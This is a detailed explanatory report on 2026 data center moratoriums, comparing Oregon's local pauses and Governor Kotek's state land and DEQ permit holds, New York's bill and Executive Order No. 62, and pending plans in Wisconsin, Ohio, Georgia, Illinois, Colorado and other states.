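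The council scheduled a November 17 vote on extending the moratorium by up to six months, to late May 2027. Without an extension, developers could apply again after November 24, but they would have to follow the October zoning rules. Hillsboro's experience suggests that 120 days is enough to decide where data centers may go, but not to also study their effects and write detailed standards.

### Towns with no projects to stop

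Woodburn, a smaller city between Portland and Salem, had no data center applications when its council voted unanimously for a moratorium. OPB's *Woodburn council passes moratorium on new data centers* (2026) reports that a California company, Verrus, had looked at the city but had no near-term plans to build there. City Manager Scott Derickson warned that a single project could need more water than Woodburn can supply. His warning resembles the public-facilities argument, but the council chose a 120-day pause. City of Woodburn's *Woodburn Declares A 120-Day Data Center Moratorium* (2026) says the moratorium stops the city from accepting, reviewing or approving data center proposals and does not affect other industries. Some residents want a permanent ban, but one councilor doubted the city could impose one.

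Hood River, on the Columbia River, had even less data center development to stop. A standard data center needs about 40 acres, and no commercial or industrial parcel in the city could hold one, according to Gorge Radio's *HR Council Moves Toward Moratorium On Data Center Development*. Councilor Anna Cavalieri voted to have staff draft a moratorium but called it "a solution looking for a problem". The council passed its resolution in April, to last through the end of 2026, and has since renewed it. Walker's *Data center pause renewed by Hood River City Council* calls the resolution "largely symbolic". Its original term of more than eight months was well over the 120-day limit for a compelling-need moratorium. A developer might have been able to challenge it, but would have had no reason to without suitable land in the city.

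Washington County, which surrounds Hillsboro, considered a moratorium on September 1 and decided against one. Megaw reports that 93% of the county's unincorporated land is rural, and the county doesn't allow data centers there. Only eight parcels had the right industrial classification, and all eight already had buildings on them. Nobody had applied to build a data center. The commissioners described the situation as "a de facto moratorium" and agreed to draft a resolution acknowledging residents' concerns.

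That description is misleading. The county would have to approve any application that met its existing criteria, so the shortage of land is what keeps data centers out. If the county began turning away valid applications, it would probably need to follow the moratorium statute. In 1999 the Land Use Board of Appeals ruled that the city of Stayton had imposed a moratorium by refusing to consider annexation requests until it updated its inventory of buildable land.

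Two other cities in the county also stopped short of a formal moratorium. Beaverton passed a resolution supporting a ban, and Tigard told its staff to stand down. Developers seemed unlikely to build a large data center in either city. The progressives who won control of Washington County in November could reconsider the county's decision, but a moratorium there would change little unless more land became available.

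### Kotek's orders on land and permits

Kotek's first steps applied to state land. During the summer she canceled the sale of about 32 acres of it in Salem for a data center. On September 8 she told every state agency to pause requests for state land from data center projects unless the agency had already approved them. The pause covers sales, leases, land-use permits, easements and rights-of-way, according to the Oregon Governor's Office's *Governor Kotek Pauses Work on Requests for State Land*. It could also affect a campus on private land if its power line or water pipe had to cross state property.

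The pause lasts until July 1, 2027, unless the governor or the legislature acts sooner. Its legal basis is strong, because an owner can usually decline to sell or lease land. But the state "currently lacks authority to enact a statewide moratorium", according to the same announcement. KLCC's *Gov. Tina Kotek says she now supports a data center moratorium* (2026) quotes Kotek telling protesters outside the Capitol that the pause was "what I can do right now under Oregon law".

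The state halt probably didn't stop much construction. OPB's *Kotek’s push against data centers unlikely to slow expansion in Eastern Oregon* (2026) reports that local officials in Eastern Oregon, where more than 50 data centers were already online, expected building there to continue.

Kotek's next order reached private land. On Friday, October 9, she wrote to Leah Feldon, director of the Oregon Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ), ordering her to pause approvals of new air and water pollution permits for data centers until July. The Corvallis Advocate's *In Effect, Gov. Kotek Just Put a Statewide Moratorium* (2026) reports that the order covers expansions as well as new sites, and applies to permits under both state and federal law. It doesn't revoke existing permits, so data centers already running can continue.

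The air permits matter most because of backup generators, which in Oregon commonly run on diesel. More than 40 data centers permitted or proposed in 2025 had a combined 6,000 MW of backup generation, according to DEQ figures in Megaw (2026), *Oregon Pauses New Data Center Projects on State Land*. That averages up to 150 MW each, far more than one emergency generator would supply.

The hold on water permits has a narrower effect because a data center that sends its wastewater to a city sewer may need neither of the two main types. Kucinski (2026), a DEQ official, outlined these for the state's data center advisory committee as a federal permit for discharges into surface waters and a state permit for disposal on land or underground.

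The permit hold has a weaker legal basis than the pause on state land. Kotek's office describes the hold as covering "certain air and water permits within the agency's administrative authority". The office thus presents it as a matter of how DEQ manages its work and avoids claiming the power to declare a moratorium. A developer could argue that DEQ's job is to decide applications, and could quote Kotek's admission in September that the state lacked authority for a moratorium.

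The hold may also conflict with federal deadlines. The Clean Air Act generally requires a decision on a permit for a major new source of pollution within a year of a complete application. The hold lasts almost nine months, so DEQ could still meet the deadline for an application completed in October, but the deadline for one completed before July 2026 would fall during the hold. The conflict may affect few projects, because many data centers limit how long their generators run and so avoid being classed as major sources.

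No court appears to have ruled on the hold. How long it actually delays permits will also depend on whether DEQ staff keep reviewing applications in the meantime. If they do, and withhold only the final approval, many permits could come through soon after July 1. Greg Abbott's office also distinguished between reviewing applications and approving them during the Texas freeze.

### One project under both halts

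Suppose a developer wants to build a data center with diesel generators in Oregon City. Until March 4, the city's moratorium blocks the land-use application and DEQ won't approve the air permit. If the city lets its moratorium lapse, the developer can start the local review but still can't get the air permit until July. If the city extends its moratorium by the full six months, DEQ could issue the air permit in July, but the land-use application would have to wait until September.

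The state hold also applies to projects that a local moratorium exempts. A developer who applied to Hillsboro before July 27 can continue with the city's review, but still needs DEQ's approval for any generators that don't yet have a permit. The practical difference is large because projects that already have local applications are usually closer to construction than those a moratorium stops.

A city can therefore be stricter than the state by refusing land-use applications for longer or writing tougher zoning rules. But it can't issue an air permit in DEQ's place, even if it wants a data center. Umatilla ran into this limit in October.

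### Umatilla's emergency

Umatilla is a small city on the Columbia River in Eastern Oregon. More than a dozen large data center campuses, most of them Amazon's, have been built around it in recent years. On October 20, the city council declared an emergency "due to the threat of widespread financial loss" from Kotek's permit hold, according to OPB's *Oregon counties, cities say data center moratorium could cost them millions* (2026).

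City Manager Dave Stockdale argued that Umatilla shouldn't have to wait to act until companies had abandoned investments or the city had lost jobs and essential services. Councilors hoped the declaration would persuade Kotek to reverse the order and would rally other data center towns, and they didn't rule out legal action. The declaration doesn't require DEQ to issue anything.

The city expects to forgo millions of dollars in tax revenue. The $5 billion in the headline of Udinmwen (2026), *Oregon city declares state of emergency over data center ban*, is private funding at risk, most of which would pay for buildings and equipment and never reach the city's budget. Stockdale has also said that bankruptcy isn't being considered.

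How much Umatilla loses depends on whether companies delay their projects or leave. A nine-month delay would mostly postpone the revenue, though even that could hurt a city that had already budgeted for it. If Amazon moved a campus to another state, the loss would last for years. Amazon has warned that thousands of Oregon jobs are at stake (McNamara, 2026, *Amazon Says Thousands of Oregon Jobs Are on the Line*), but it has an interest in getting its permits.

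The state had also changed its tax rules before Kotek acted. Since June 5, new data centers haven't been able to get property tax breaks through Enterprise Zones, Oregon's largest property tax incentive program, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New Oregon Law Impacts Data Center Development Statewide* (2026). A new campus might therefore owe more local tax than one built under the old rules, so a town like Umatilla has more to lose from a halt. The change also gives companies less reason to choose Umatilla.

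Eastern Oregon is divided on the issue. Sykes, a county commissioner, told OPB in September that the decision "should be left to the counties". Jim Doherty, a Republican who once served on the same county board, traveled from Boardman to Salem to speak at the rally where Kotek announced her pause on state land, and said "the honeymoon is over". At the Umatilla meeting, resident Mary Cahill worried about how much the city was spending and whether it relied too heavily on data center money.

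Kotek's office replied to the rural governments that Oregonians expect "thoughtful, responsible decisions about data center development". A survey commissioned by OPB partly supports this, with nearly two-thirds of likely voters favoring a temporary ban. But a statewide majority doesn't settle whether Umatilla should bear the cost of a halt that is most popular elsewhere. Oregon could compensate towns that lose revenue or exempt places that want data centers, though an exemption wouldn't address effects on the shared grid or on air and water beyond the town.

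### What happens on July 1

The legislature convenes in January, and Kotek wants it to pass a statewide moratorium, according to Willamette Week's *Kotek pauses all consideration of state land for data centers* (2026). Both major candidates for governor had backed a moratorium of some kind by late October. The state's advisory committee is due to finish its recommendations by the end of December.

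Oregon's constitution limits a regular session in an odd-numbered year to 160 days unless two-thirds of each chamber votes to extend it, so the 2027 session should end around late June, just before both of Kotek's pauses expire. New laws normally take effect months after a session ends. DEQ could therefore resume approvals in July, before a statewide moratorium begins, unless lawmakers attach an emergency clause, which lets a law take effect at once, or the governor extends the hold.

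## How does New York's statewide moratorium work?

New York's legislature acted before its governor, unlike in Oregon, where the governor halted permits and is now asking lawmakers for a moratorium. On June 4, 2026, New York's legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act, which combines a one-year halt on state permits with permanent rules for large data centers. Instead of signing it, Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, issued Executive Order No. 62 on July 14, which imposed a narrower moratorium immediately. The order is still in force, and as of early December Hochul had not decided whether to sign the bill.

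### Was New York first?

New York was the first state to halt data center permits statewide. Maine's legislature had earlier passed the first such bill, which would have stopped large projects for 18 months. Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it in April (Casper, 2026, *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers*). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that she objected because it would have blocked a data center in a town that had struggled since its mill closed.

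Long and Webb (2026) report in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* that lawmakers in 15 states had introduced moratorium bills by mid-July, and that only the bills in Maine and New York had reached a governor. Texas and Oregon followed New York within three months, and their governors also acted by instructing agencies. If Hochul signs the bill, New York will probably also be the first state with a moratorium in statute.

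The bill's sponsors introduced it on June 1, and three days later the Senate passed it 44 to 16 and the Assembly passed it 102 to 39, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. *New York eyes nation-first moratorium on data centers* (King, 2026) reports that advocates had wanted a three-year ban and that Assembly Speaker Carl Heastie called the one-year version a compromise. Assembly leaders said the state had to step in after hearing from local governments and residents, according to *Legislature moves ahead on plan to slow data centers* (Roy, 2026).

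### The two texts compared

The table compares the text of the New York State Assembly's *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026) with the terms of the order. Most of the order's terms come from Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). DEC is the Department of Environmental Conservation, which issues the state's air and water permits. DPS is the Department of Public Service, the staff of New York's utility commission.

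| | The bill | The order |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Peak demand of 20 MW or more | 50 MW or more |
| What DEC must do | Issue no permit, registration, license or other approval | Hold applications for discretionary approvals, including for expansions |
| Exempt uses | Manufacturing; research at sites that a public research institution controls | Manufacturing, research, education and medical care |
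| Exempt projects | Those under construction when the act takes effect; renewals and modifications of existing permits | Those whose applications DEC had found complete before July 14 |
| Start | When the bill becomes law | July 14, 2026 |
| End | One year later | When DPS submits its final environmental study and findings |
| Studies | A DEC report on the industry's effects, within 18 months | The DPS study; a DEC report on water rules, within 12 months |
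| Household bills | Separate electric rates that make large data centers cover the full cost of serving them | DPS must consider a fund for grid improvements that data centers would pay into |
| Energy | For sites of 5 MW or more, one-third renewable power from 2030, two-thirds from 2035 and 90% from 2040 | DPS must consider having data centers pay for new clean power |
| Water | Separate water rates; developers pay to prevent harm to local supplies | No new rules until DEC has reported |
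| Labor and host towns | Prevailing wages or a union agreement from 5 MW; developers fund local improvements | Guidance for towns that negotiate with developers |

DEC is the only agency that must withhold permits under either text. Towns can still approve or refuse data centers. Texas's August pause mainly stopped utilities from connecting data centers to the grid, which neither text does. The bill would also bar the utility commission from approving a utility's request to change its rates unless the request included a separate class for large data centers.

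The order covers only discretionary approvals, which makes it much narrower than the phrase "construction ban" suggests. An approval is discretionary if officials have to use judgment, and ministerial if they only check that an applicant meets fixed requirements. Davis Polk advises clients that they can still obtain ministerial approvals, such as registrations and coverage under the state's existing general permits for water discharges. Builders in New York commonly use such a permit for stormwater from construction sites. New York's order appears to allow these stormwater approvals, whereas in Texas they got through the freeze because of an automated system. The bill would stop both registrations and any "other form of approval" for a year.

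A campus that buys its power from the grid and its water from a city might therefore need few DEC permits. Projects that need only local approvals can continue, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). A campus designed to run on its own gas turbines almost certainly can't continue.

The exemption for complete applications may not cover a developer who had filed all the DEC forms by July. Under New York's environmental review law, an application for a project with potentially serious effects generally isn't complete until the agency leading the review has accepted a draft environmental impact statement, which can take many months to prepare.

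DEC can also require applicants to state in writing whether a permit relates to a data center. Kosek and Lee (2026), in *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, think this question is what mainly extends the Order's reach, since an application for a generator or a well may not otherwise mention the data center it would serve.

DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) describes both the order and the bill as exempting education and medical care, but the bill contains neither exemption. A private university that wanted to build a 20 MW computing center would have to wait under the bill but not under the order.

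The order is stricter than the bill in some respects. It covers expansions, while the bill would let an existing campus expand if it needed only a modification of its current permit. The order also suspends DEC's review of incomplete applications. The bill only stops DEC from issuing permits, so staff could review applications during the year and approve them the day it ended.

### What happens when the year is over?

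Hochul's order sets no end date for the moratorium, although news reports usually describe it as lasting one year. Kosek and Lee agree with Foley & Lardner that the halt continues until DPS submits its final study, so developers will wait longer if DPS is late. But Kosek and Lee write that DPS must submit the study within 12 months, while Foley & Lardner find no fixed deadline in the order. The governor's office has said the review could take up to a year, according to MeriTalk's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*. A full-year review would end the pause around July 14, 2027.

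DEC would then resume work on the applications it had held. The study, called a generic environmental impact statement, covers the effects of data centers as a class, including noise, air quality and energy demand. Under state rules, a later project that stays within the conditions set by such a study may not need its own full review. The study could therefore make some approvals faster than before the moratorium.

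The order doesn't automatically lead to permanent limits on data centers. DPS has to "consider" a New York Grid Acceleration Fund, which would collect money from data centers in advance for grid upgrades. The fund would include an insurance pool in case a company abandons a project after a utility has built lines for it. A working group had 90 days to report on who should pay for such lines. The guidance for towns, due by mid-September, can help them bargain over childcare funding or local hiring, but developers don't have to agree to anything in it.

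The bill's halt would last one year from the day it became law. If Hochul signs in late December 2026, DEC could issue permits again in late December 2027, about five months after the order is supposed to end. But DEC's report on the industry wouldn't be due until June 2028. For up to six months, the agency could approve large data centers without the findings the pause was meant to provide. The order avoids this problem by ending only when its study is finished.

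The bill's other rules would remain after the moratorium ended. DEC couldn't approve a large data center until at least three months after a public hearing in the host community, which the developer would have to pay for. Residents would have to receive 30 days' notice, with details of the project's energy use, water use and tax breaks. A developer could avoid extra delay by holding the hearing during the moratorium.

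The protection for household bills would take longer, because utilities would have until June 1, 2030, to put the new rates fully into effect. Those rates would have to charge large data centers the whole cost of the lines and equipment built for them, plus any increase in the price of power that their demand causes. Measuring that increase will be difficult, because new power plants, fuel costs and the weather also affect prices, and companies would have good reason to contest the calculation.

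### A moratorium by order or by statute

Hochul can withdraw or rewrite her order at any time, while ending the bill's moratorium early would require another law. Reversal is less likely than it was in Texas, because Hochul won reelection by a wide margin on November 3 (Lewis, 2026, *Here's where key legislation stands with Gov. Kathy Hochul*). But her administration could narrow the order to allow one valuable project, without a vote or a hearing.

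An order is also easier to challenge, because a governor can't use one to change a statute. New York's Uniform Procedures Act generally gives DEC 15 days to tell an applicant whether an application is complete, and the application counts as complete if the agency misses that deadline. The act then sets deadlines for a decision. A developer that applied in August could argue that its application became complete by default and that DEC must now rule on it. Hochul avoided the most obvious conflict with the act by exempting applications that were complete before July 14, but the argument about newer ones is unresolved. The bill would remove most of this risk, since the legislature can override its own earlier deadlines.

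Signing the bill wouldn't cancel the order. A 100 MW project already under construction would be exempt from the bill's moratorium, but any incomplete DEC application would stay on hold under the order until DPS finished its study. The order doesn't cover a 30 MW project, but the bill would once it became law, unless construction had already started. Developers of projects between 20 and 50 MW therefore have a reason to start construction before Hochul decides whether to sign.

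### How many projects are affected?

The order cites nearly 12 GW of data center requests waiting to connect to New York's grid in May 2026, more than a third of what the state uses on a hot summer day. More than 8 GW of that arrived in 2025. Best Law Firms put the queue of large loads at 48 proposals and about 12 GW at the end of 2025. *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026), a press release from the bill's sponsor in the New York State Senate, gives a lower figure for data centers alone, 28 projects with 9,682 MW. The larger total may include factories and other big customers.

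As in Texas, a grid queue greatly overstates what developers will build. Bisnow's *Data Center Moratorium On Gov. Hochul's Desk* counts $10 billion of projects due by 2030. Construction often costs $10 million or more per megawatt, excluding chips, so $10 billion would build roughly 1 GW at most. The capacity at stake in the next few years is probably much closer to 1 GW than to 12 GW. The bill would affect a proposed data center on River Road in Tonawanda, near Buffalo, according to BTPM's *Hochul* (2026). The more than 130 data centers already operating in the state can continue. These figures don't show how many applications DEC is holding, which would be the best measure of what the order has stopped so far.

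### Is the order too weak?

Supporters of the bill welcomed the order but still want Hochul to sign the bill. Anna Kelles, an Assembly sponsor who had first proposed a three-year moratorium, called the order the beginning of "an important process" and the bill the next step (French, 2026, *NY Democratic lawmakers, environmental groups continue push for data center rules*). In an August document from the New York State Assembly (2026), Kelles said the bill draws on three of her earlier bills and two by colleagues, one on protecting ratepayers and one on benefits for host communities.

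Upstate residents have made the same case. On August 21, people at a rally in Binghamton called for stronger rules, and an organizer told Pipe Dream, Binghamton University's student newspaper, that communities there could not afford higher utility bills. About 200 people gathered in Lansing, in the Finger Lakes, to urge Hochul to sign, according to *Pressure builds on Hochul to sign broader data center bill* (2026). The advocacy group Food & Water Watch wants the bill's protections in place when the moratorium expires. It also praised the town of East Fishkill for adopting a three-year moratorium, far longer than either state halt is meant to last.

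The difference between the two thresholds probably has little effect on total capacity, though much of the public argument has been about it. The 28 projects in Gonzalez's count average about 350 MW, seven times the order's limit. The bill's lower threshold would matter to a town facing a 30 MW proposal. For everyone else, the better argument for the bill is that the order makes almost no permanent changes.

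### Objections from business, unions and the governor

Ken Pokalsky of the Business Council of New York State objected to the bill's "expansive and unworkable mandates", according to Inside Climate News' *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium*. Ed Nadeau, president of the New York State Pipe Trades Association, opposed only the freeze. "We want these jobs," he said, and his union has trained members for this work for years. Hochul's order imposed the freeze but left out the bill's wage and apprenticeship requirements, so by his reasoning his members are worse off than if she had signed only the permanent rules.

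The Lexington Institute, a think tank that opposes the bill, argues in *Gov. Hochul’s Data Center Moratorium Veto Deliberations* that upstate New York badly needs the investment. Mills gave a similar reason for her veto in Maine. The argument is stronger for a town like Tonawanda than for New York as a whole, because the town gets the construction jobs and tax revenue while much of the cost of a strained grid falls elsewhere. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Long and Webb that the industry worried less about New York itself than about the precedent.

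Hochul had earlier said that municipalities should decide, as News From The States reported in June. Her office now accepts a statewide pause but describes the bill as complex and in need of more work. It says an order was the fastest way to act while talks with lawmakers continued. The bill shows some signs of haste, such as the gap between the end of its moratorium and the deadline for its report. But lawmakers could easily correct a date, so the gap isn't much of a reason to reject the rest of the bill.

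### The bill in December

New York's legislature passed more than 750 bills in its 2026 session (Hughes, 2026, *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*) and sends them to the governor over the rest of the year. Gonzalez spoke at a rally for the data center bill on December 2, when it was on its way to the governor (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*).

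Once the bill arrives, Hochul has 10 days to act. According to Greenberg Traurig's *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor’s Approval*, she can sign it, veto it, or sign it with a chapter amendment, an agreement that the legislature will pass a second bill early the next year to change the first. In July, Rockland County Business Journal's *Governor Hochul Signs Executive Order Imposing One-Year Moratorium On Large Data Centers* reported that she was expected to veto it and that there were talks on ending the industry's sales tax breaks.

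A chapter amendment looks like the easiest compromise. Hochul could ask for the order's 50 MW threshold and a later start for the renewable energy rules, and the sponsors would still get separate rates and mandatory hearings. She might also ask them to drop the one-year halt, since her order already covers the largest projects. If they agreed, the rules would become permanent state law, but Hochul could still end the moratorium on her own.

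## What are other states preparing for 2027?

Outside New York, Texas and Oregon, most state plans for data centers depend on legislatures that don't meet until January 2027. Incoming governors in Wisconsin, Ohio, Georgia, Michigan and New Mexico back some kind of moratorium or pause, but none can count on a quick law. Republicans can block a bill in Ohio and Georgia, and Democratic leaders in Wisconsin don't want one. In Michigan and New Mexico, a law passed early in the year may not take effect for months.

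Trackers disagree on how many governors have promised a pause. *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* (Thomas, 2026) counts nine states, including those that have already acted, while The Information counted 12. Some pledges are conditional and others changed during the campaign, so the total depends on how strictly a tracker reads them.

### Wisconsin

Democrats will control Wisconsin's governorship and both chambers of its legislature from January 4, yet a moratorium law looks unlikely.

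Governor-elect David Crowley, the Milwaukee County executive, began his campaign supporting the industry. Early in the Democratic primary, he talked about Wisconsin's opportunity to become an AI and data hub for the world (Spears, 2026, *Data Centers a Hot Issue As Governor’s Race Takes Off*). In July 2026, he said the state shouldn't automatically end all its tax incentives for data centers. He narrowly won the primary in August against Francesca Hong, the only Democratic candidate who wanted a one-year moratorium. Crowley argued that a moratorium would do nothing about Wisconsin's existing data centers, and he preferred strict rules for both existing and new ones. He also proposed allowing only union labor on construction sites and encouraging companies to bring their own clean energy.

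His Republican opponent, Tom Tiffany, then ran an ad calling him "Data Center David Crowley". Tiffany didn't support a moratorium either, and in January he had called data centers an exciting new technology, but he wanted to repeal the tax break. In a July poll by Marquette Law School, 73% of Wisconsinites said the costs of data centers outweighed the benefits. By mid-October, Crowley had said he would sign a repeal, according to Focal News' *Crowley backs ending Wisconsin’s data center tax breaks* (2026).

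On October 20, two weeks before the election, Crowley called for a pause. Focal News' *Wisconsin data center review prompts Crowley to urge temporary halt to projects* (2026) quotes him as saying "there should be a pause" while a statewide environmental review is under way. The review is part of a settlement with the Sierra Club, which sued the state's Department of Natural Resources in July for issuing permits for a Vantage campus in Port Washington without a full environmental impact statement. The department must study the industry's effects across Wisconsin by January 2028, and Vantage will pay for the study.

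A pause tied to that review could last about a year from Crowley's inauguration. The settlement requires a study, but its reported terms don't stop the department from issuing permits in the meantime. Crowley would have to order a pause or get one from the legislature, and since winning he has talked more about disclosure and protecting ratepayers.

Wisconsin's incoming Democratic legislative leaders, Dianne Hesselbein and Greta Neubauer, plan to start with bills their members have already written, according to WisBusiness' *Dem legislative leaders plan new guardrails on data centers* (2026). Neither favors a moratorium, which Neubauer said is "not the frame we're in right now." *New Democratic leadership eyes Wisconsin data center regulations* (Kertscher, 2026) reports that a ban on nondisclosure agreements and the repeal of a $2 billion tax break are both possible.

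Crowley could try a permit freeze instead. Wisconsin's governor appoints the head of the Department of Natural Resources, so Crowley, unlike Gina Hinojosa in Texas, would be giving orders to his own appointee. But a freeze would go against the wishes of the leaders whose votes he needs for everything else.

### Ohio

Amy Acton, the Democratic governor-elect of Ohio, said on July 27 that she supported a "conditional moratorium" on new data centers. Her conditions cover costs, union labor, transparency and environmental standards (Henry, 2026, *Candidates highlight data center plans. Next Ohio governor will select regulators*). She also wants developers to supply their own energy and to build on brownfields (previously developed land, often polluted) instead of farmland.

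Signal Ohio interprets Acton's plan as a ban on data centers unless they meet her conditions. If that is right, the plan could allow some projects immediately and block others permanently, whereas the halts in New York and Oregon stop even well-designed projects until a set date or the end of a study. The farmland rule would probably exclude the most sites, because large campuses need a lot of open land.

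Republicans kept both chambers of the legislature, which convenes on January 4, a week before Acton takes office. Much of her plan needs their votes, as WYSU's *DeWine* (2026) points out, and Thomas notes that she hasn't said whether she would use an executive order. She could ask the Ohio Environmental Protection Agency, whose director she will appoint, to hold back air permits. But the agency would have trouble using a developer's failure to hire union electricians as grounds for refusing an air permit.

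The governor also appoints the five members of the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio, which sets the conditions of electric service. One member's term normally ends each April, so Acton won't have chosen a majority until 2029 unless someone leaves early.

Republicans could also act before Acton takes office, because the old legislature is still meeting in a lame-duck session (the weeks between an election and the start of new terms). Data centers are one of the open questions for the session (Donaldson, 2026, *Data center action one question facing Ohio lawmakers during lame duck*). The day after the election, Policy Matters Ohio, a think tank that wants more regulation, warned that bills in this session could make data centers harder to regulate (Stein, 2026, *Voters want data center regulation*). Governor Mike DeWine, a Republican, could sign such a bill until January 11, and Acton would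 then need Republican votes to repeal it.

DeWine has left the future of the state's data center tax exemption for her to decide. He had paused new requests for the exemption by early June, according to the policy-tracking firm MultiState, and said in August that the decision should be his successor's.

### Georgia

Keisha Lance Bottoms, the Democratic governor-elect of Georgia, wants "a pause on all new construction", Thomas reports. Her promise is broader than Acton's, but she will probably need the legislature to carry it out. In April, she told an Atlanta television station that she would ask for a moratorium as governor, according to the Washington Examiner's *Kemp warns Lance Bottoms’s anti-data center approach dangerous for Georgia*.

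Georgia's legislature convenes on January 11, and Bottoms takes office that week. Democrats appear to have won the House, but the AP doesn't list Georgia among the states where Democrats gained full control, so Republicans must have kept the Senate. For the past two years, Republicans have blocked attempts to pause the state's data center tax breaks (Hansen, 2026, *How will Georgia's data center deluge fare after midterm elections?*), so a construction moratorium would be difficult to pass.

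Supporters have a model in a 2026 Georgia General Assembly bill that would have barred every county and city from issuing permits for data center construction until March 1, 2027. It exempted permits issued before July 1, 2026. Unlike New York's halt, the bill would have stopped projects that need only local approvals. It never reached the governor, and sponsors would now have to write new dates because the original end date falls only seven weeks into the new session.

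Bottoms could get changes to data centers' electricity terms more easily than a moratorium. Democrats won a 3-2 majority on the elected Public Service Commission, which sets Georgia Power's terms for data centers and can change them without the Senate's approval. Brionté McCorkle of the advocacy group Georgia Conservation Voters told Hansen that voters' dislike of data centers was really about affordability. If she is right, new electric rates could address much of the complaint without a moratorium.

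Georgia will have a governor who supports data centers until Bottoms takes office. Brian Kemp, a Republican, continued to champion them in August while other governors were restricting them, according to AJC's *How Georgia's governor became the champion of its data center future* (2026). His main objection to a statewide moratorium is that it would also stop communities that want a data center, as FOX 5 Atlanta's *Warnock, Kemp clash over Georgia data center boom* reports. The objection has some force in a state where metro Atlanta now leads the country in data center construction, but it is weaker when customers elsewhere have to pay for part of a project, such as new power lines.

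### Michigan, New Mexico and Maine

Michigan's incoming governor has called for a pause, and Democrats will control both chambers of the legislature, which convenes on January 13. But under Michigan's constitution, a new law takes effect 90 days after the legislative session ends, unless two-thirds of each chamber votes for an earlier date. The session usually runs until December, so a moratorium passed by a simple majority in spring 2027 might not begin until early 2028. Democrats could end the session early, as they did in 2023, or the governor could begin with a permit freeze.

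New Mexico's incoming governor also backs a moratorium and will have a Democratic legislature. Lawmakers meet for only 60 days, from January 19 to March 20. An ordinary law from that session would take effect around June 18, but an emergency law, which needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber, could take effect when the governor signs it. A moratorium could affect at least one very large development, the $165 billion Project Jupiter, which was already facing delays.

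Maine could move faster than either because its lawmakers already have a bill to work from. Both chambers passed an 18-month moratorium in 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. She leaves office on January 6, and The Information listed Maine among the states where the winning or leading candidate for governor had called for a pause. The new legislature would have to pass the bill again, and some of the members who voted for it are gone.

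### New Hampshire, Iowa and Utah

Kelly Ayotte, the Republican governor of New Hampshire, has proposed a data center pause as part of the state's 2027 budget. The legislature convenes on January 6, she must present her budget by February 15, and the new budget year begins on July 1.

Putting the pause in the budget would force opponents to remove it openly, because lawmakers have to pass a budget but can let an ordinary bill die in committee. Lawmakers could also trade the pause for something else in the final negotiations. New Hampshire already lets towns adopt moratoriums, so a state pause would matter most in places whose officials want a data center or have not written any rules.

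Iowa elected a Democratic governor, but Democrats did not win full control of the legislature. Lawmakers return on January 11 and will have to address the state's role in regulating data centers, according to News From The States' *Data center policy a ‘ubiquitous’ and ‘pressing’ issue for state lawmakers* (2026). They could set statewide standards or limit what counties do, which could affect local measures such as Linn County's 18-month freeze.

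MultiState reports that Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, issued an executive order in the spring that places new restrictions on building and running data centers. Republican governors have restricted the industry in several ways, but Greg Abbott of Texas is the only one of them who has halted approvals statewide.

### Illinois and the POWER Act

Democrats control both chambers of the Illinois legislature, and Governor JB Pritzker wants data centers to pay more for electricity. Even so, lawmakers have failed to pass the state's main data center bill, the POWER Act, in two sessions this year.

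The Illinois bill would require data centers to report their water use, sign agreements that benefit their host communities, and pay for their own energy from renewable sources, according to the Daily Herald. It failed when the regular session ended on May 31. Bloomberg Government's *Illinois Joins Ohio in Ordering Pause on Data Center Tax Credits* (2026) reports that Governor Pritzker then paused state tax incentives because lawmakers had not raised data centers' electric rates. He planned to try again in the veto session, a short fall meeting where lawmakers consider the governor's vetoes and other unfinished business.

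Those talks also broke down, according to *Data center inaction* (Dougherty, 2026). Senator Ram Villivalam, a sponsor of the POWER Act, has also sponsored a bill that environmental advocates call a "skinny" version of it. Environmental groups have responded by asking for a moratorium instead of the full bill, because projects approved while lawmakers negotiate can go ahead without the new rules. A January 2026 analysis by the University of Virginia's Weldon Cooper Center counted 67 proposed data centers in Illinois and 115 already operating (cited in *Illinois is 'not quite ready' to pass data center regulations*, Route Fifty, 2026).

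The lame-duck session in January is the last chance to pass this version, according to *Negotiations Over Illinois Data Center Regulations Stall* (Gopal, 2026). Passing it should be somewhat easier than in December. Under the Illinois constitution, a bill passed between June and December needs three-fifths of each chamber to take effect before the following June, but from January 1 a simple majority is enough. Lawmakers have until January 13, when the new legislature takes office and all unfinished bills die.

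An April poll found that 68% of Illinois voters backed the act, though the Illinois Clean Jobs Coalition, which campaigns for it, ran the poll. Public support isn't the obstacle, but general support doesn't settle disputes over the act's details, such as how much renewable energy a company must buy and by when.

### Colorado and Virginia

Colorado is still trying to attract data centers while it prepares to restrict them. Focal News' *Colorado Lawmakers to Renew Data Center Fight in 2027 Session* (2026) reports that two competing bills died late in the 2026 session after an attempt to merge them failed. One would have required large operators to build or buy enough renewable energy to match their annual electricity use starting in 2031. The other would have offered sales and use tax exemptions to companies that invested $250 million in infrastructure and paid at least 110% of the average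 local wage.

At least 18 Colorado cities and towns have passed moratoriums while they decide what rules to write. The Colorado Municipal League, which represents 269 municipalities, says lawmakers could direct state officials to give local governments a framework. The league's lobbyist, Bev Stables, thinks the political pressure to pass something is even higher than in 2026.

Colorado lawmakers are likely to see three kinds of bill when their session opens on January 11. State Representative Junie Joseph is drafting a moratorium on hyperscale data centers that would last until comprehensive rules are in place. Senator Cathy Kipp and Representative Kyle Brown are revising an energy bill that failed. Kipp also expects a new bill with tax incentives, though she doubts that lawmakers will want to subsidize such wealthy companies.

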